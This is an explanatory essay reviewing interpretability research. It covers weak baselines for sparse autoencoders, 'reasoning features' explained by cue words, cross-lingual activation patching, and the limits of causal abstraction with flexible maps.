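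They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine above 0.8 with any direction in the SAE. An SAE can account for variance without recovering the features because, with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations of 20 directions can approximate the same vector.

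In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones.

That is less of a failure than it looks from the percentages, because the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences at the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used. An SAE that finds only these features has still captured much of the data, which helps to explain its high reconstruction score. But it has missed nearly all the rare features, and the reconstruction score alone does not show this.

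Unlike these features, real ones are not independent of one another. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its average best cosine was 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features were active, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by limiting what the SAE can learn:

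- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns the thresholds and the directions.

They trained these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with ordinary SAEs on four scores. Two of the scores were explained variance and an automatic interpretability score, for which GPT-4o-mini had to separate 50 passages that activate a feature from 50 that don't.

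The third, sparse probing, trains a probe on only the feature whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept, such as a sentiment or a programming language.

The fourth, causal editing, tests whether editing features can change one fact and leave others intact. For example, it replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and for preserving the others.

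The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma, each with 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
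| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does well on both. The frozen encoder also does much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

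"Match" is also too strong for the individual comparisons. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. But the differences are often small, and the more important result is that a good score depends so little on learned features. Guessing would get 0.50 in sparse probing, so the frozen decoder, whose directions are meaningless, achieves 87% of the full SAE's improvement over guessing.

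One reason is that, with 73,728 features to choose from, some will be related to almost any concept by chance. The activations come from a trained Gemma model, so they contain information about the concept, and even a random feature can pick up part of it. A good probing score is therefore evidence about Gemma's activations more than about the SAE.

The editing scores should be compared with about 0.5, the expected score for an edit that changes nothing, because such an edit fails on the target fact but preserves all the others. One frozen SAE on Llama failed altogether, with an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing, but still scored 0.485. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored only 0.527. Similar editing scores in Llama, or in the later Gemma layer, where the full SAEs scored 0.51, are therefore weak evidence about the baselines. Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative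 because the full SAE and the soft-frozen one both score well above 0.5 there, while the frozen decoder scores only slightly above it.

### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

The soft-frozen SAE, which gives the most striking results, can still learn a great deal. Its encoder is free, and a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees. Suppose that a direction starts at r and a true feature f is at right angles to it. Training can move the direction to

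d = 0.8r + 0.6f

which has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, as required, and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen directions can therefore lean strongly towards features, even though they can't reach them.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within reach of a random starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly cannot match a given feature exactly, but its directions may still be meaningful. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

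The researchers chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also seem to stay close to where they start. After 5% of its training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. They suggest SAEs may learn mainly to select from a large set of nearly random directions, but don't claim to have confirmed this.

A defender of SAEs might object that testing features one at a time is unfair because they work in groups. Korznikov and colleagues respond that people label and steer features individually, and that the baselines remain competitive when a probe can use five features. Their results give the objection some support, though. In layer 12 of Gemma, the full SAE's lead over the frozen decoder grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five, and its lead over the soft-frozen decoder grows from 0.06 to 0.13.

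Nalagatla and colleagues built a non-random baseline for SAEs without training anything. It is a dictionary of 16,000 groups of tokens whose output weights in Gemma 3 4B have similar signs. They compared it with a published SAE of about the same size on four sets of documents, where the task was to identify properties such as topic or language. The SAE was more accurate with one feature (0.89 against 0.84), slightly more accurate with ten (0.95 against 0.94), and equally accurate with 50. Much of what sparse probing tests can therefore be done by detecting which kinds of words a document contains. The SAE's lead with one feature suggests that some of its features represent a whole topic, but most of that lead disappeared on two of the datasets when the researchers measured signs relative to average activations in running text.

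In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a small Qwen model changed which SAE features are active together. They also detected the change when they replaced the SAE with a dictionary of random directions, so the finding doesn't depend on the SAE's features being meaningful.

### Do reasoning features respond to reasoning?

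An SAE feature can reliably detect a pattern in text and still have the wrong label. Many researchers look for "reasoning features" by comparing a feature's activity on written reasoning with its activity on other text. But written reasoning contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so this comparison would also select a feature that only detects "wait".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features in six models, including two sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used two collections of reasoning, one of mathematics problems and one of questions on many subjects, and compared them with ordinary web text. For each feature, they took its highest activation in each passage of 64 tokens and calculated

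d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

This measure, Cohen's d, expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest d. In the main experiments, the average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so the features did distinguish reasoning from web text.

### Inserting the cue words

Ma and colleagues then found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted them into ordinary text. If a feature's top tokens were "wait", "but" and "let", one version of the test would put these three words before a passage about something else. Other versions scattered the tokens through the passage, replaced existing words with them, or inserted short sequences. If a feature responds to reasoning, inserting a few words should not activate it.

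They again measured the resulting rise in activation with Cohen's d and classified each feature by the version of the test that affected it most. The table shows some results for the mathematics problems, as percentages of the features tested.

| Model and layer | Large effect (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
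| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Reasoning-trained Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8 | 9 | 29 | 54 |

Across the main experiments, on the Gemma 3 models and the reasoning-trained Llama, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly to the inserted words. This range favors the cue-word explanation because it includes small effects and counts only the most successful of several attempts. The share with a large effect was 23% to 66%. In the two Gemma 2 models, that share never exceeded 8%. Cue words therefore explain many supposed reasoning features in some models but few in others.

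### Searching for counterexamples

For features that the inserted words did not activate, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It first proposed what the feature might be detecting, based on the tokens and passages that activated it. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. This counted as a success if the activation was more than half the feature's highest value on the original reasoning samples.
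- Paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. These had to keep the content and bring the activation below 5% of that value.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three successes of each kind. In the main experiments, it examined 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal wording such as "We are given".

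The paraphrases are the stronger evidence, because a feature for reasoning should not almost stop activating when the same argument is reworded. The overall count of zero is harder to interpret, because even a good detector makes some mistakes, and a search with ten attempts might find them. Running the same search on features known to track a simpler concept would show how often a reliable feature passes. Gemini also made the final classification itself, from all the evidence it had gathered.

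Steering adds little evidence that these features are involved in reasoning. When Ma and colleagues strongly amplified each of three top features in Gemma 3 12B, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The largest fall was 24 points, though they describe the effects as minimal changes or declines. This fall shows that amplifying a feature can damage the model's answers, which could happen whether or not the feature has anything to do with reasoning.

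### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find the cue rather than the reasoning. They model the activations for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as "wait", and g is a random combination of k − 1 other directions that represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The SAE already has all the correct directions and only sets the feature values. With the penalty λ, the best value for a feature is its true value moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the true value is smaller than λ/2 in magnitude.

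Suppose a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and the variation is spread over 100 directions. The cue keeps a value of 0.8. The variation has the same total strength as the cue, but its value in any one direction is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. The SAE therefore sets most of these values to zero and retains about 1% of the variation's squared size, compared with 64% of the cue's. Ma and colleagues prove that the variation's retained share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

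The model assumes, however, that everything about reasoning except the cue is scattered evenly over many directions. If a network had a single direction for noticing a mistake, for example, the SAE could keep it as easily as the cue. The theorem explains how SAE features could capture cue words instead of reasoning if reasoning has no direction of its own, but it doesn't show that reasoning lacks one. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

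They also limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing reasoning with other text. Their tests don't rule out that a feature responds to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that the relevant information is spread over many features or stored nonlinearly.

### SAE features and ordinary probes

When labels are available, a linear probe trained directly on the activations is a simpler alternative to an SAE. The SAE computes its features from the same activations, so it can lose information about the concept but not add any. It might still make the remaining information easier to use, for example when there are few labelled examples or when the test data differ from the training data.

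The comparisons with frozen and untrained dictionaries only compare one set of features with another, so they don't settle this. Most of the evidence that Korznikov and colleagues cite from other studies is unfavourable to SAEs. They cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. They also cite work by Smith and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues in which SAEs did worse than other methods on practical tasks, including steering. Someone who wants to detect a known concept therefore has little reason to prefer an SAE feature before trying a probe. SAEs have a clearer purpose when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

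### Weak metrics and unreal features

If a random network or a random dictionary scores high on a metric, the metric is weak, but the features of a trained SAE may still be real. Heap and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that SAEs find only what random networks also contain, and Korznikov and colleagues criticize evaluation methods, not SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues also found features with both high entropy and high interpretability only in the trained model, which is a reason to think that SAEs do find some learned structure.

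Other evidence does raise doubts about the features themselves. In the artificial data, most SAE designs missed the great majority of the true features. SAEs trained on the same data also learn different features. Chen, Le and colleagues cite one study in which such SAEs shared only about 30% of their features, and another in which individual features changed with the random seed but the space they spanned did not. This suggests that SAEs reliably find the part of the activations that matters but divide it up somewhat arbitrarily. The claim that a network has a particular feature is therefore less well supported than the claim that it contains the information, unless the feature reappears in SAEs trained from different seeds.

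The reasoning features of Ma and colleagues have a different problem. A feature that responds to "Let's break down" may be stable, and it detects a real property of the text, that the writer is about to explain a plan. Calling it a reasoning feature misinterprets it, and a better SAE would not correct that mistake.

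## Interventions: concepts shared across languages and algorithms fitted to random networks

Interventions like those on Othello-GPT's board representations and Claude's emotion directions test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, because changing something the network doesn't use should have no effect. These tests aren't conclusive, because researchers choose which activations to change and what to replace them with, and a flexible enough search can find a change that has the expected effect for some reason other than the network's use of that information.

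In activation patching, the replacement comes from the network itself. One runs the network on two inputs, a source and a target, and copies some activations from the first run into the second:

h(target, position i, layer j) ← h(source, position i′, layer j)

Patching copies activations from a source run into a target run, which then continues as usual. Suppose the source prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of" and the target prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If copying the activations at the end of "Colosseum" to the end of "Eiffel Tower" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those activations contain something that determines the city. It could be the location, the identity of the building or just the word "Colosseum", since patching copies everything the activations contain.

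### Moving a concept between languages

Using two languages is one way to separate a concept from a word. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and then a new word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the source prompt was to translate "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. For 200 such pairs, they first copied the activations at the very end of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time.

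| Layer patched | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

At this position, the output language is therefore in place a few layers before the concept. To get the missing combination, "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues instead patched the end of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the last. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave a high probability to "book" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the concept without changing the output language.

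A model could produce this result even if it had a separate representation of "book" for each language and a separate routine for each pair of languages. Patching every layer at that position is close to replacing the French word in the prompt with a German one, and a model that can translate German into Chinese would then produce the right Chinese word.

To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five source prompts, with words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation vector is the sum of a shared concept and a language, the average is

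(1/5) Σ (z_concept + z_languageᵢ) = z_concept + (1/5) Σ z_languageᵢ

and the concept survives intact. Averaging five unrelated representations should produce a muddle. In fact, the average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a single source did, and the same improvement appeared in five other models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the benefit doesn't come just from cancelling out the peculiarities of each prompt.

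However, one of the five source words was Chinese, so the average included activations for the word that the model had to produce. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues patched activations averaged over non-English source words into a prompt that asked for a definition in English. The resulting definitions matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when prompted directly. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words that belong to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

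### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, extends this from single words to a small computation. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in three languages. They traced the answer through features from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but approximates part of the network's computation. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to and the language, then replaced one group at a time.

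| Group replaced | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | "Hot" features from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in that language |

Features taken from an English prompt thus worked in French and Chinese, but the overlap between languages was only partial. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, and only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation. The features also affected English output words more directly than French or Chinese ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that English is the default output.

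The synonym experiment required activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and it began to work at about four times. The features may therefore be only part of what the model normally uses to find a synonym. Activations that far outside the usual range may also have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

To see whether sharing across languages is widespread, the researchers counted the features active on both a paragraph and its translation, and divided by the number active on either. In the middle layers, this overlap was much higher than for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The overlap was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably between Chinese and the two European languages.

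### Could aligned word vectors do the same?

Word statistics are similar across languages. "Dog" appears near words for barking and leashes, and *Hund* appears near their German equivalents. One can therefore often rotate the word vectors of one language onto those of another so that translations land close together. In this shared space, the average of the vectors for *Buch*, *boek* and *libro* should lie near the Chinese word for "book". The equation that Dumas and colleagues use to explain why averaging works would hold for these vectors too, so the success of averaging doesn't show whether a model has a shared concept or a multilingual table of word associations.

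No study appears to have made this comparison. A suitable baseline would align static word vectors for all the languages, using a dictionary that leaves out the test words. It would then average the vectors of the same source words that Dumas and colleagues used and choose the nearest Chinese word. If averaging improved the baseline as much as it improved Llama 2, aligned co-occurrence would be enough to explain the improvement. The patching would still show that Llama 2 uses the shared representation.

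Unrelated text is a weak baseline for the overlap between a paragraph and its translation because the two share a topic as well as a meaning. A stricter baseline would compare an account of a football match with a translated account of a different match.

Ambiguous words would better distinguish the explanations. The German word *Schloss* means both "castle" and "lock", but a static table of word vectors gives it a single vector. If patching its activations from a sentence about a door made the model produce the Chinese word for "lock", and patching from a sentence about a king produced the word for "castle", the activations would have to contain the word's meaning in context. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku already go somewhat beyond a static table. Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and similarity alone is a poor way to tell opposites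 from synonyms. But common pairs of opposites are easy to memorise, so rarer words would better test whether the model has a general operation.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching tests one piece of information at a time. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether an entire algorithm describes what a network does. The algorithm has intermediate variables, and the researcher matches each one to some part of the activations. An interchange intervention then makes the same change in both systems:

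1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace the matching part of its activations with the part from the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. A network can solve a task perfectly and still score badly if it solves it differently from the algorithm.

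Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it has two activations:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1. A natural algorithm stores p, stores q and combines them. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). If h₁ stored p, replacing it with its value from the source would make the output true. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is false and h₁ doesn't store p.

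The network stores p along a direction that mixes the two activations. Rotating (h₁, h₂) by 20 degrees recovers (p, q). Rotating the activations, replacing the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and an output of true, which matches the algorithm's output. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find rotations that make the network's outputs after interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible.

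Geiger and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, (w = x) = (y = z). They found an alignment with 100% accuracy between the network and an algorithm that first computes w = x and y = z. The network's representations of these two variables could not be decomposed into representations of the separate objects, so the network seems to compute the relations themselves.

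In their second task, a language model judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search again found an alignment with 100% accuracy, this time for a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. Closer inspection showed that this "variable" consisted of the identities of the two words. The model had not yet worked out the relation at that point, although the score alone would have suggested that it had.

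### When every algorithm fits

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map between activations and variables, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
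- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough activations, in a suitable order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Random and trained Transformers almost always satisfy the second assumption, which also helps explain why the theorem holds. If the activations identify the input, they determine the value of every variable that any algorithm computes from it. An unrestricted map can extract whichever variable the researcher is looking for, and can turn each altered value back into activations that produce the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, because the map itself can compute the algorithm.

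Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks experimentally, using a trainable reversible network as the map. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy for a small random network, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second task was to identify an indirect object. After a text such as "Juana and Kristi went to the bar. Kristi gave a mango to", the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the first or the second name reappears as the giver. On Pythia language models with random weights, the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training.

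These scores have the same explanation as a large probe's success on ELMo. The order of the names can still be recovered from the random network's activations, and a map with eight trained layers can learn to use it. Fits achieved in practice sometimes fall short of the theorem, though. For an algorithm that stores the first of the four objects, every kind of map stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps.

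### Linear maps, simpler maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps. On the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end, as a measure of what the model has learned should. But the restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Small recurrent networks trained by Csordás and colleagues store a symbol's position in the size of its vector, so the vectors for the same symbol at several positions lie on a single line. Linear maps can also learn too much. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, they scored higher than the network did on the task itself.

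Researchers could also report how complex a map has to be, as description length does for probes. The indirect-object results fit this idea well, because maps with only one or two layers became perfect later in training. However, nobody has a principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, which is the dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title. Researchers who use simple maps may miss what the network does, but if they allow complex ones, they may credit the network with a computation that the map itself performs.

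A third reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited sample. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their map failed on the new names. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model stores their order.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their answer to the theorem on this point. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, and compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. In their view, such a minimal fit gives control over the network but may explain little. An explanation should also predict what the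 network will do in untested cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, she should also succeed with pairs of arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

This makes the quality of an explanation depend on what someone wants to predict, which may disappoint a researcher who hoped to find the one algorithm that a network really runs. But it gives a reason to reject the maps for random networks, which would not predict anything outside the data that produced them.

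### The subspace illusion

Linear maps have their own problem, which Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described in 2023. For example, a network might have two activations. The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for all ordinary inputs, but any other value would change the output. Neither helps the network distinguish the two kinds of input.

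Now take a base with activations (−1, 0) and a source with (1, 0), and replace only the part of the base that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two inputs differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second activation is now 1, so the output changes, but only because the intervention created a connection that the network did not have. Copying both activations from the source gives (1, 0), which has no effect. The output change alone would wrongly suggest that the network stores the difference in the diagonal.

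Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such cases are not necessarily illusions. A network's real representation of a concept may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, in which case an accurate intervention would also change the activations along those directions.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested claims that are almost certainly false. One was that a model chooses between "is" and "are" according to the subject's gender, which no competent model of English does. Yet in Pythia-1b, they found an alignment under which replacing the "gender" of "the man" with that of "the woman" made plural verbs more likely. The alignment was a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. Pure rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

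They also proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. A stricter version of the theorem covers rotations, so restricting the map to linear functions does not solve this problem.

The example of gender is harmless because nobody would believe it. Their other example concerns a plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by computing whether to carry a one. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier work had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Two further tests suggest that the model does not use what the map found:

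- Deleting the two coordinates lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average.
- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison case, the real agreement between singular or plural subjects and their verbs, each prompt already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

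The first test is inconclusive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that deleting one pathway may have little effect because others compensate. The results also don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since it may store one nonlinearly.

### What a convincing intervention needs

Showing that a network uses a concept takes more than an intervention that changes the output. The direction that changes the output should also be the one along which ordinary inputs differ, and the altered activations should stay within the range the network normally produces. Deleting the information should harm performance more than deleting a random part of the same size, unless there is separate evidence that the network has a backup.

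If researchers trained a map to find the intervention, they should run the same search on networks with random weights and on an algorithm known to be false, such as choosing verbs by gender. If a map succeeds in either test, it can succeed without the concept. Dumas and colleagues copied or averaged whole activations and trained nothing, so their result can't come from a map that learned to translate. Their study lacks the comparison with aligned word vectors, which addresses a different rival explanation.

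The effect should also carry over to inputs unlike those used to find it. In the sum 36 + 59, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the last digit comes from 9 + 9. The citation contains no plus sign and never mentions 1959, so a feature that responded only to the wording of sums would not be expected to be active there.
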